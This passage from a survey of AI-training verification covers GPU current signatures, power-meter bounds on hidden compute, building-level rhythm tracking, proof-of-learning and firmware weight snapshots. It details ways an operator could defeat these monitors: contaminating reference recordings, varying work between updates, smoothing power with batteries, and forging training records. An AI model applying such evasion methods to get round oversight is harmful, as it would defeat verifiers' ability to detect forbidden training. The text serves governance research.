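This kind of detector is a one-class detector, like the one in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, but its single class is the permitted work rather than training. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, describe the method as suited to problems where examples of the other class are missing, poorly sampled or hard to define, and disguised training fits that description well.

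*A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) explains a known weakness of this method. A one-class detector has examples on only one side of the boundary it must draw, whereas an ordinary classifier has them on both. This makes it hard to decide how far beyond the examples the permitted region should extend. A boundary that is too tight causes false alarms, while one that is too loose can let hidden work go undetected.

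Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tested signatures with readings from outside the chip, and published one in November 2026. The detector was an isolation forest. To build each tree, the program takes a random sample of permitted windows, picks one feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It then splits the two parts in the same way, and so on. Windows in the crowded middle of the sample take many splits to separate from their neighbours, and those at the edge take few. A new window follows the same splits down every tree. If it is unlike the permitted work, it soon ends up alone or nearly alone. The usual score is:

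score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ c)

Here c is the number of splits that a typical window needs. With the usual 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 5.1 scores 0.71. The score is a poor measure of how different a window is, because a window far outside the permitted work ends up in the same outermost branches as one just outside it.

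### Twenty-three hours of current

Kimpson used a single H200 and the same kind of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, and took about 200,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings lasted five seconds each, while Kimpson collected 23.4 hours in 62 runs over several days. Continuous recordings allow researchers to test whether the detector can find short bursts of training hidden inside permitted work.

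All the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards and much smaller than the 4 to 21 billion in the earlier experiment. The declared work was decode, prefill and an idle GPU. Training ran openly in some recordings and under five kinds of disguise in others: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular, adding padding, and lowering the power limit.

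The detector scored five-second windows using 25 features that do not depend on the absolute size of the current. It learned from just under an hour of declared work, which included no AI training. The threshold was the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in a separate half-hour of decode and idle recordings. Kimpson calls the two sets of recordings together the reference.

The detector flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of the other classes. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings from the development period, though the detector was not trained on them. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones.

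For continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started only when three of five successive windows were flagged. The test day contained 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, that alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that were not cut short by the end of a recording. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, not far above the two seconds that the alarm rule requires. In 47 of these episodes an alarm was already active when the training began, perhaps left over from the previous episode, so the monitor raised a new alarm for 141. Kimpson repeated the test with stricter and looser thresholds and alarm rules, and the monitor detected all 188 each time.

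For comparison, Kimpson also built an ordinary classifier from examples of training, declared work and non-AI work on the same GPU, leaving out each class of disguise when testing it. It detected all 188 episodes too. Its only real weakness was irregular timing, where detection fell to 76 per cent in the worst run. The two detectors differed more in their alarms on other work:

| Work on the test day | Hours recorded | Signature check | Ordinary classifier |
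|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decode | 0.475 | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 alarm | No alarms |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

The signature check thus raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but for nearly all of that time the GPU was doing nothing. The inference lasted 28 and a half minutes. If no alarm occurs in a recording, and alarms come at random, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is:

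upper bound = 3.0 ÷ hours recorded = 3.0 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour

A rate of 6.3 an hour would mean about 150 false alarms a day on every busy GPU. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one a day would take 72 hours of inference without an alarm. There is no false-alarm rate for prefill on fresh recordings, because neither the test day nor the recordings used to set the threshold included prefill.

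The scores were also close together. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else, including all the training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629. In the hardest of the runs where training ran alongside inference, the lowest window score was 0.658. Kimpson estimated how much the threshold might have moved with different recordings, and the upper end of the range was 0.641, only 0.017 below that score. The few declared windows that scored above the hidden training were all the first window of a decode run, so the start of a job may need separate treatment.

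The disguises could also have been harder to detect. Nobody adjusted them to defeat this detector, and they did not include LoRA diluted with inference, the disguise that had most reduced detection in both earlier studies. Kimpson tested one GPU serving one small model. A company that serves many models to a changing number of users would have much more to declare, and the experiment does not show how the error rates would change as the reference grows.

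### An alarm means undeclared work

An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared, whereas an ordinary classifier raises an alarm when it detects something that resembles training. The check was in alarm almost continuously during matrix multiplication and other non-AI jobs, correctly, since the operator had not declared them. It also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so that no network learned anything. The check's score doesn't distinguish training from non-AI work either, because both fall in the same narrow range.

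Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. Treating alarms this way works only if inspectors can respond to each one, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how many people the verifier must employ.

### Loud and silent failure

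The signature check depends entirely on its reference, and Kimpson deliberately corrupted the reference in several ways. Some faults caused a loud failure, in which the monitor raised alarms during declared work and so revealed that something was wrong. Others caused a silent failure, in which the monitor raised no alarm during hidden training.

If the reference leaves out a declared workload altogether, the monitor raises so many false alarms that the mistake is obvious. For example, an inspector might record decode and forget that the GPU will also be idle at times. With such a reference, the monitor still flagged hidden training, but it was also in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. When prefill was missing, it flagged all the prefill. Such a monitor is useless until someone completes the reference.

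A subtler mistake had the opposite effect. The detector again learned only from decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time. Because the detector had not learned from idle windows, it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its output looked the same as it would on an honest operator's GPU.

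An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training a network while the inspector makes the reference recordings. Either the detector learns to treat training as permitted, or its threshold rises too high for it to flag training. Kimpson tested both effects, and in some cases a small amount of training in the reference hid later training, again with no unusual alarm to warn the verifier. The inspectors' hardest job may therefore be to make sure that the reference recordings are genuine. Kimpson likens this to verifying nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is authentic.

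The most important remedy is for the inspector to witness the recordings while the operator cannot run anything else. The inspector should also spread the recordings over several days. In one check, a reference taken from about four minutes of decode on a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days. The main reference, which combined several days, flagged 5 of 850 decode windows across four recording sessions. Testing the finished monitor on fresh recordings of each declared job would usually expose a missing workload, though a threshold that is too high can hide that fault too.

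The verifier can also run known training on the GPU and check that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged all the ordinary training in Kimpson's recordings, while the one made insensitive by the idle recordings flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the fault. Contamination can be harder to find this way. Disguised training resembles permitted work more closely than ordinary training does, so a threshold can rise just enough to miss disguised training while still catching ordinary training. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier then needs examples of disguised training, though only for testing, which partly cancels the method's main advantage.

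### A published classifier on new recordings

Kimpson also used the recordings to test an existing training detector on work that was not in the data used to build it. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's unhardened and hardened classifiers from the data released with *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* and applied them to the new windows. The percentages below are the share of windows that each classifier flagged as training.

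| Kimpson's recordings | Unhardened classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |

Hardening made the classifier catch the run it had missed, but also made it classify ordinary prompt processing, called prefill, as training. A chatbot does prefill for every question, so the hardened classifier would continually raise false alarms on a commercial server. The two classifiers differ only in the disguised recordings, so those recordings must have caused the change. Some of the disguises mixed training with inference, and all the inference in that study was prefill, so the classifier may have learned to associate prefill with training.

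An average over all the declared work would have hidden the problem. Kimpson had decided beforehand that a classifier would count as usable only if it flagged at most 20 per cent of declared inference. The hardened classifier flagged 16.7 per cent and passed, because there were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows. A verifier should therefore ask for a separate false-positive rate for each kind of permitted work.

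The comparison is imperfect. Kimpson took readings more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp and without one of their filters, and the rebuilt classifier was right only 90.8 per cent of the time on their original data, against the 97 per cent they had reported. All the prefill came from a single run. But the equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kimpson also made 300 new recordings to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same GPU and probe as for the other recordings, and built a third classifier from them. With a threshold based on decode and idle time, this classifier also flagged all the prefill and detected only 0.6 per cent of the hardest disguised run, so the difference in jobs was enough to cause these errors.

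Kimpson's own classifier, which was developed using examples of this prefill among other data, flagged only 4 per cent of it. A training detector therefore seems to need recordings of the permitted work almost as much as the signature check does, even though the default approach was supposed to let the verifier do without them.

### Computers that run anything

The owner of a personal computer can hardly supply such recordings. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described the underlying difficulty in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks. Researchers had long tried to detect intruders by learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging everything else. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new, and that normal traffic varies so much that unusual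 events are often harmless.

Kimpson accepts the point and proposes a treaty that requires the operator to declare every workload. Permitted behaviour would then be limited to what was declared, and anything undeclared would be an anomaly by definition. A government or a large company could sign such an agreement and comply with it, since it already plans what its data centres will run.

People with gaming computers don't know months in advance which games they will be playing. They install new programs without thinking of them as new workloads, and updates change the programs they already have. In Kimpson's experiment, when the reference contained only one of two phases of inference with the same small model, the other phase set off constant alarms. A game missing from the reference would presumably also set off alarms for as long as the owner played, although nobody has tested a game.

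A regulator might try to record popular software once for everybody, on each model of GPU, much as Baker and colleagues suggest for data centres. It would need to know whether a signature from one card fits another card of the same model, and whether it still fits when the graphics settings or the player change. Kimpson's experiment does not answer either question, since all the recordings came from one GPU. A larger library of permitted work would also cover more of the possible patterns, so disguised training would probably have a better chance of resembling something in it.

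Some of the permitted recordings might already contain training, such as those of games that use NVIDIA's Neural Radiance Cache. It is unknown whether such a small amount would make a detector miss larger training runs.

A law forbidding undeclared work on home computers would restrict nearly all software in order to limit one kind. The signature check makes more sense for machines that do the same few jobs every day. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to do this, running inference for a small number of popular models. Some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and installed them in servers. Those GPUs might also do the same few jobs every day, and their owners could declare what they run.

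## Models of power draw: how much work can hide, and what a building's meter sees

The signature check detects undeclared work but does not measure how much, and a rule with a FLOP threshold depends on the amount. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham published two papers on power measurement in October 2026. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter, whatever the computation is for. The other paper tests whether a whole building's meter readings are enough to identify a large training run.

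### Why one reading fits many workloads

The first paper starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip would draw without doing any arithmetic. Suppose a meter reads 400 watts and the overhead is 100. The other 300 watts could power 300 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 150 trillion at 2 picojoules each. The meter reads 400 watts in both cases, and measuring for longer doesn't distinguish them.

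The energy per operation depends on the job, so the verifier can't look it up. On an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, the researchers measured a range from 0.79 picojoules for multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as often as possible. The number format made the most difference, changing the energy used by a factor of about 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.9, because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. The chip's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it, so they assumed a further factor of 1.5.

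### How much work can hide

The derivation assumes that nobody can falsify the meter and that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. The total energy over a window then has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead energy

The verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used, with the declared work at its highest cost and the overhead at its highest level. If the declared work in fact costs less, or the overhead is lower, the operator has energy to spare. Dividing the largest possible spare energy by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the first limit:

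hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of their cost + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The second limit is time, since the hidden work must fit into the part of the window that the declared work leaves free. The bound β is the smaller of these two limits, divided by the number of operations the chip could do in the whole window at full speed in the declared format.

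For example, suppose a chip can do 100 operations in a window and the operator declares 50. A declared operation uses between 1 and 2 joules, the overhead is between 20 and 30 joules, and a hidden operation uses at least 1.5 joules. An honest operator might use as much as 50 × 2 + 30 = 130 joules. A dishonest one might do the declared work with as little as 50 × 1 + 20 = 70 joules, which leaves 60 joules for hidden work, enough for 40 operations. The chip has time for 50 hidden operations, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.40.

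Declaring more work allows more energy for hidden work but leaves less time for it. With 80 declared operations, there would be enough energy for 60 hidden ones but only enough time for 20. The worst case for the verifier is 56 declared operations, when energy and time each allow 44 hidden ones and β is 0.44.

### Results on the A100

In the worst case for the A100, β was 1.16, with 42 per cent of the chip's capacity declared. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as the researchers expect for anyone secretly training a leading model, β would be 0.66. The meter is more useful when the operator declares that a GPU is idle, since the same formula then gives a β of about 0.26 because there is no declared work to mask the hidden work's power draw.

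These are upper limits that real schedules may be unable to reach. To see how much work a chip could hide, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work. One run was honest, and the other included hidden work but used no more energy than the verifier would accept. The most they hid was 0.41 of capacity, in a case where the formula's limit was 0.72.

Each hidden operation in that test used about as little energy as multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. An operation in a real language-model layer uses nearly five times as much. The same energy would therefore have powered useful work equal to only about 0.09 of capacity, although the researchers did not test this directly.

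The bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β, worst case |
|---|---:|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The GPU stays warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

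A single A100 could hide 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, in about ten and a half months if β is 1.16, or in about 17 years if β is 0.059.

To reach the 0.34 in the second row, the verifier must re-run the work and also know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, because voltage, and therefore energy use, changes with clock speed. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes no method of checking the clock speed that a verifier could use today. The 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chip and the operator's use nearly the same energy for the same work. Energy use differed by no more than 2 or 3 per cent among several A100s, but the researchers did not compare different GPU models.

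The researchers read the GPU's own energy counter, in a laboratory where nobody had a reason to falsify its readings. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the range of overhead and raise β. It would need to measure steady current, which the coil in the probe experiments could not do. No version of the bound exists yet for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

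### The rhythm of a large training run

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for large training runs by their coordinated power swings, as a whole-building meter would record them, rather than by the amount of power drawn.

The researchers had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated them with a model of training. Ko and Zhu built the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to study whether data centres could make the electricity grid oscillate. In it, power rises and falls 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The GPUs compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and draw about 30 per cent less power for the rest.

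*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the American utility Dominion found a similar oscillation, of about 0.4 cycles a second, in a year of real grid measurements. Engineers first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability, but it came from data-centre work. The fall in power can also be much deeper than in the simulation. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second.

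But in many training runs, power swings more slowly than in the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range from one swing a second to one every few tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues searched between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, so their detector might miss a run whose steps take longer than about three seconds. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of recording, but that would hardly help with the reinforcement learning run in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, where one step took nearly seven minutes.

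### Following a rhythm that wanders

The rhythm of the power draw changes during a training run because every step must wait for the slowest GPU. Overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links can slow training by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. This spreads the signal over many frequencies, so a test that looks for a strong peak at one frequency may miss it.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracking method from sonar, which astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 different frequencies. It then looks for a path, made up of one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

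score = average over the frames of (strength at the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

The strength is the logarithm of how far a fluctuation exceeds the middle value for that frame. The penalty is 1 for each step to a neighbouring frequency.

Suppose a training rhythm has a strength of 3 in every frame and moves by one step in every second frame. A path that follows it scores about 2.5. Inference may also produce a strength of 3 in every frame, but at random frequencies. If these are seven steps apart on average, the penalty for jumping between them exceeds the strength gained, so the best path follows weaker fluctuations instead. In the simulation, the program raised an alarm at scores above roughly 0.91. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best path one frame at a time without checking every combination.

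The researchers compared 200 simulated recordings of a data centre dominated by one training run with 200 in which inference replaced it. Both kinds also included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run with a steady rhythm and 96 per cent of those whose rhythm wandered most. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of the steady runs, but only 59 per cent of those whose rhythm wandered slightly and 23 per cent of those whose rhythm wandered more.

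These results came from a simulated meter that took 20 readings a second. In a separate test, two readings a second worked nearly as well, far fewer than the 38,000 a second of the slowed-down current probe. Detection fell to 33 per cent with one reading a second, and to 32 per cent when each reading was an average over a whole second instead of half a second or less. Patel and colleagues measured Microsoft's server rows once every two seconds, and at that rate the tracker did no better than chance.

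### Disguises, and a day of evidence

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight classes of disguise at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Irregular pauses hid up to 24 per cent of the recordings but made training take about 2.6 times as long. The researchers measured slowdowns for only four of the eight classes.

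Varying the amount of work between weight updates was the only disguise that hid most of the recordings. It did not slow the GPUs at all, but it made the network learn less from each token. An update based on more examples is more reliable, but beyond a certain point additional examples add little, so a run that puts very many into some of its updates wastes part of its computing. The researchers measured this loss by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens. They tested two versions of the disguise:

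| | First version | Second version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five-minute recordings hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |

The second version was harder to detect and needed less extra computing, which fell to 81 per cent when the researchers tuned the optimiser to suit it. The figure for a leading model could be quite different. A formula in the paper predicts that the first version would need only 53 per cent more computing in training that makes good use of large batches, but it underestimated the small model's figure, predicting 163 per cent when the actual figure was 267.

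Over a whole day, the detector can combine 288 five-minute windows. It compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run and finds what share of them, p, scored at least as high. It then converts this into a factor:

evidence factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that scores in the top 1 per cent has a factor of 5, while one in the middle has a factor of about 0.7. The detector multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, the chance of an alarm without the large training run is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, there were 3 false alarms in 2,000 day-long runs.

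The 87 per cent is an average over 200 runs with randomly chosen rhythms. Some rhythms were much harder to detect than others when combined with this disguise. The paper assumes that the operator knows how the detector works. Such an operator could choose one of the harder rhythms, so the chance of detection may be considerably lower than 87 per cent. Watching for longer might not help, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up over time.

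### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rise and fall in power, which loads other than training can also cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads and tested them with three classifiers that used more features than the tracker's score alone. These classifiers had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. With thresholds set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on inference, all three flagged each of the five loads as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings.

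Two of the loads were close relatives of training, since they computed gradients but left the network unchanged in the end. The other three could occur in a data centre that is following the rules:

- a program unrelated to AI that repeats a cycle of similar length;
- a GPU's power controller that makes the power rise and fall;
- inference with requests that arrive in regular bursts.

A real A100 showed an effect like the second one. Its power controller produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. This rhythm should matter less in a large building, because the controllers run independently and their swings mostly cancel out. The combined swing of 10,000 controllers is only about 100 times that of one, while 10,000 GPUs in the same training run swing together and produce 10,000 times the swing of a single GPU.

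Inference that follows a regular pattern may be a more common problem. Companies sometimes process large collections of documents overnight, or dedicate a group of servers to reading prompts, and both jobs can repeat the same steps on many GPUs at once. Scientific simulations that alternate between calculating and exchanging data might also trigger the tracker, though the study did not simulate one. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the irregular inference in the model, and the rate at a real facility could be much higher.

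Gravitational-wave researchers list the rhythms their own equipment produces and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre, but would need access to the hardware. A dishonest operator would also learn from the list which rhythms the verifier ignores.

### Simulated recordings and real buildings

All the building-level recordings are synthetic, so the detection rates are predictions about real data centres. The training half of the simulation has some support, because Ko and Zhu took their values from published measurements of GPUs and data centres, but they had no public measurements of the newest facilities to compare that half with. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference half and did not check it against real recordings. They made its fluctuations strong, but it still had no regular rhythm, the property that most affects the tracker.

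Power engineers have the same difficulty. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres affect the grid and found no model of a particular facility that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance outside the data used to fit it. Most of that research is about how data centres respond to supply faults, but the studies of power swings caused by computing also relied almost entirely on synthetic power profiles or records of how busy the computers were.

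Grid rules may also make an honest operator smooth out the rhythm. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that the main swing from 100,000 H100s in one training run is about 25 megawatts, so an operator of that size would have to reduce it. In the tracker's simulation, removing half of the swing around one frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90 per cent or more could cut it to about half.

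A battery large enough to level out the whole cycle would remove the signal at the building's meter without slowing training. The verifier could then put a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the server racks, the meters would have to be there too.

Training on a home computer would be hard to detect from a building's meter. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, or 0.4 per cent. Other appliances would presumably mask a change that small, and most household meters record far too slowly to follow it.

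### Type and amount

Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, yet a β of 1.16 means that a power meter could miss more than one GPU's worth of hidden work. Both results can be right because they use different information from the recording. The probe's classifier used the pattern of the current over time and ignored its size, and the tracker does much the same when it compares each frequency with the others. The bound uses only the total energy. In the 400-watt example, a dip once a second might show that the GPU was training, but it would not show whether the GPU was doing 150 or 300 trillion operations a second.

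The detection rates may be too favourable to the verifier, because they apply to disguises that researchers thought of and tested, and an operator may find a better one. The bound β may instead be too favourable to the operator, since it allows for every combination of costs within the measured ranges, including some that no real schedule could achieve.

If all training is forbidden in a building, recognising the type of work could be enough to start an inspection. A FLOP threshold is harder to enforce with a power meter, because the operator may be allowed to fine-tune models or run small training jobs. The tracker would detect those too, but it could not show which ones exceeded the threshold. To determine that, the verifier would need compute accounting or a re-run of part of the work.

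## Proof-of-learning and timed challenges

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs a record of how the run went. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) worked out what that record should contain. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to let a developer who hires other people's computers check that the work was done properly, rather than to verify treaties.

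### Repeating part of a training run

The trainer saves four things as the run goes along:

- **Checkpoints**, which are copies of the weights taken every k steps.
- **The order of the data**, meaning which examples went into each batch.
- **Signatures of the examples**, short codes that would no longer match if the trainer later swapped in different data.
- **The settings**, such as the optimiser and the learning rate.

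The verifier begins with the starting weights. They should look like random draws from the distribution the trainer declared. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the record. The two rarely match exactly, because hardware and software introduce small rounding differences, so the verifier accepts the stretch if:

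distance between repeated weights and stored weights ≤ δ

For example, the weight in the introduction's one-weight network starts at 2 and becomes 2.18 after one step and 2.3276 after two. If k is 2, the trainer stores 2 and 2.3276. If δ is 0.001, a verifier who repeats the two steps and gets 2.3275 would accept the record, but would reject it if the trainer had stored 2.5.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as training did. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier repeat only the Q largest jumps between checkpoints in each epoch (one pass through the training data), since a false record is likely to contain jumps that honest training would not make. The main costs are:

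storage = (total steps ÷ k) × size of one checkpoint

share of steps repeated = Q × k ÷ steps per epoch

Suppose a network has 100 million weights of four bytes each, and the trainer runs ten epochs of 1,000 steps with k set to 100. Each checkpoint takes 400 megabytes, and all 100 take 40 gigabytes. If Q is 1, the verifier repeats 10 per cent of the steps. Saving checkpoints twice as often would double the storage to 80 gigabytes and halve the share of steps the verifier repeats, and therefore checks, to 5 per cent.

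The verifier also needs the data for the steps it repeats. If it repeats 10 per cent of each epoch, it would see about 65 per cent of the dataset after ten epochs (1 − 0.9^10), because the examples are shuffled each epoch. A company with secret data might refuse to share it. Storage also grows quickly with larger models, because the verifier can't resume training with Adam unless the checkpoint includes Adam's running averages. For the 8-billion-weight model described earlier, each checkpoint with those averages would take 96 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints would take nearly 10 terabytes.

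### A proof covers only the run it describes

Even a perfect proof-of-learning shows only that the claimed training run took place. It would be just as valid if the operator had also trained a forbidden model on other chips, or on the same chips a week later. This doesn't matter in an ownership dispute, which concerns one model. But a verifier enforcing a limit on training needs to know that no forbidden run took place, and an operator who has carried one out will not submit a record of it.

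Proofs of declared runs can still help the verifier account for the operator's chip time. Suppose an operator has 5,000 H100s, which supply 150,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. The operator attributes 100,000 chip-days to a declared training run and 45,000 to inference. The remaining 5,000 chip-days could have supplied at most about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, which is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. But if the verifier repeats some of the training steps and finds that the declared run needed only 80,000 chip-days, 25,000 are unexplained, enough for 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

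Like Scher and Thiergart's count of chip-hours, this works only if the verifier knows how many chips the operator has and can check what each was doing.

### Weight snapshots and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It would also store a hash of those weights where the owner can't change it. The owner would later have to produce weights that match the hash, along with a record of the training run that led to them.

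In a large run, each chip holds only part of the network, but even that part contains millions of numbers that a different training run would almost certainly not reproduce. The verifier checks the record with methods like those of proof-of-learning. If the record is genuine, the verifier can see how much computing the run used and whether the run broke the rules. Shavit would treat a refusal to provide the record as a sign of guilt.

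Snapshots could also help detect reinforcement learning. A server that only generates answers for a reinforcement learning run still holds weights from an unfinished model, and the owner would have to explain where they came from. With LoRA, the snapshot would have to include the added weights, since the original weights would match a finished model that the verifier might already know.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its firmware. Shavit argues that most such attacks would leave physical damage, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. They would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They don't need to find every chip in a forbidden run, because one is enough:

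chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the run × chance that such a chip has a snapshot)^inspections

In one of Shavit's cases, an operator owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of about 10^25 operations over a year. At the H100's full speed, the run takes 314 chips, or 0.314 per cent of the total. Each chip takes snapshots at random times, about once every ten days, so the chance that it has taken at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A single inspection therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance of finding evidence. With 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 a month, the chance of catching the run reaches 90 per cent.

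The operator gains almost nothing by changing the pace of training. A run completed in one month would need about 3,800 chips, and 62 inspections in that month would give the same 90 per cent chance of catching it. Real training runs also use chips at well below full speed, so they would need more chips than the calculation assumes and be easier to catch.

Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. By the same formula, catching a run of 10^24 operations would take about 7,600 inspections a year. A run of 10^22, where monitoring begins under the draft treaty, would take about 764,000, or more than seven for each of the 100,000 chips. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests setting the threshold lower to compensate.

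For runs of about 10^25 operations, the number of inspectors looks manageable. Shavit calculated that 232,000 inspections a year would be enough in a hypothetical world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

But the system is a design with several unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. It also has to detect when a snapshot is needed, since the same chips run climate models and other work with no weights to record. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell a training job from an unrelated one, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the owner lets the verifier monitor.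 Inference is easier to handle, because the weights in a snapshot should match a model whose training the verifier has already checked.

### Why the records are hard to trust

Later work showed that false records could pass verification even when they took less computation to produce than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explained in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* why nobody has been able to prove such a scheme secure. One reason is that the verifier has to set a tolerance δ for hardware noise, but there is no precise model of how that noise affects the weights as training continues. The verifier therefore can't choose a tolerance that provably accepts honest records while leaving a cheat as little room as possible.

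The scheme also assumes that someone who already has the finished weights can't construct a convincing history for them with less computation than training takes. A neural network can end up with many different sets of weights, depending on the course of its training. To prove the assumption, researchers would need to know whether a given set of final weights could have come from only one course of training. Fang and colleagues identify this as an open problem in learning theory.

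Even a proof of that assumption would not be enough for a treaty. Jia and colleagues wanted forgery to take at least as much work as training, so that a thief would gain nothing from forging a record. An operator who wants to pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one has already done the training and may be willing to do as much work again to produce a false record.

### Cheaper checks and stricter ones

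*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore aimed for a scheme that would withstand any forgery an operator could feasibly compute, even an expensive one. The scheme was meant to let a verifier confirm which data a model had learned from. The trainer would have to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, using random numbers it couldn't change later, which would leave it much less freedom to invent a training history afterwards.

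They also found a test that needs no retraining. A network tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar examples it has never seen. The test measures this as:

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

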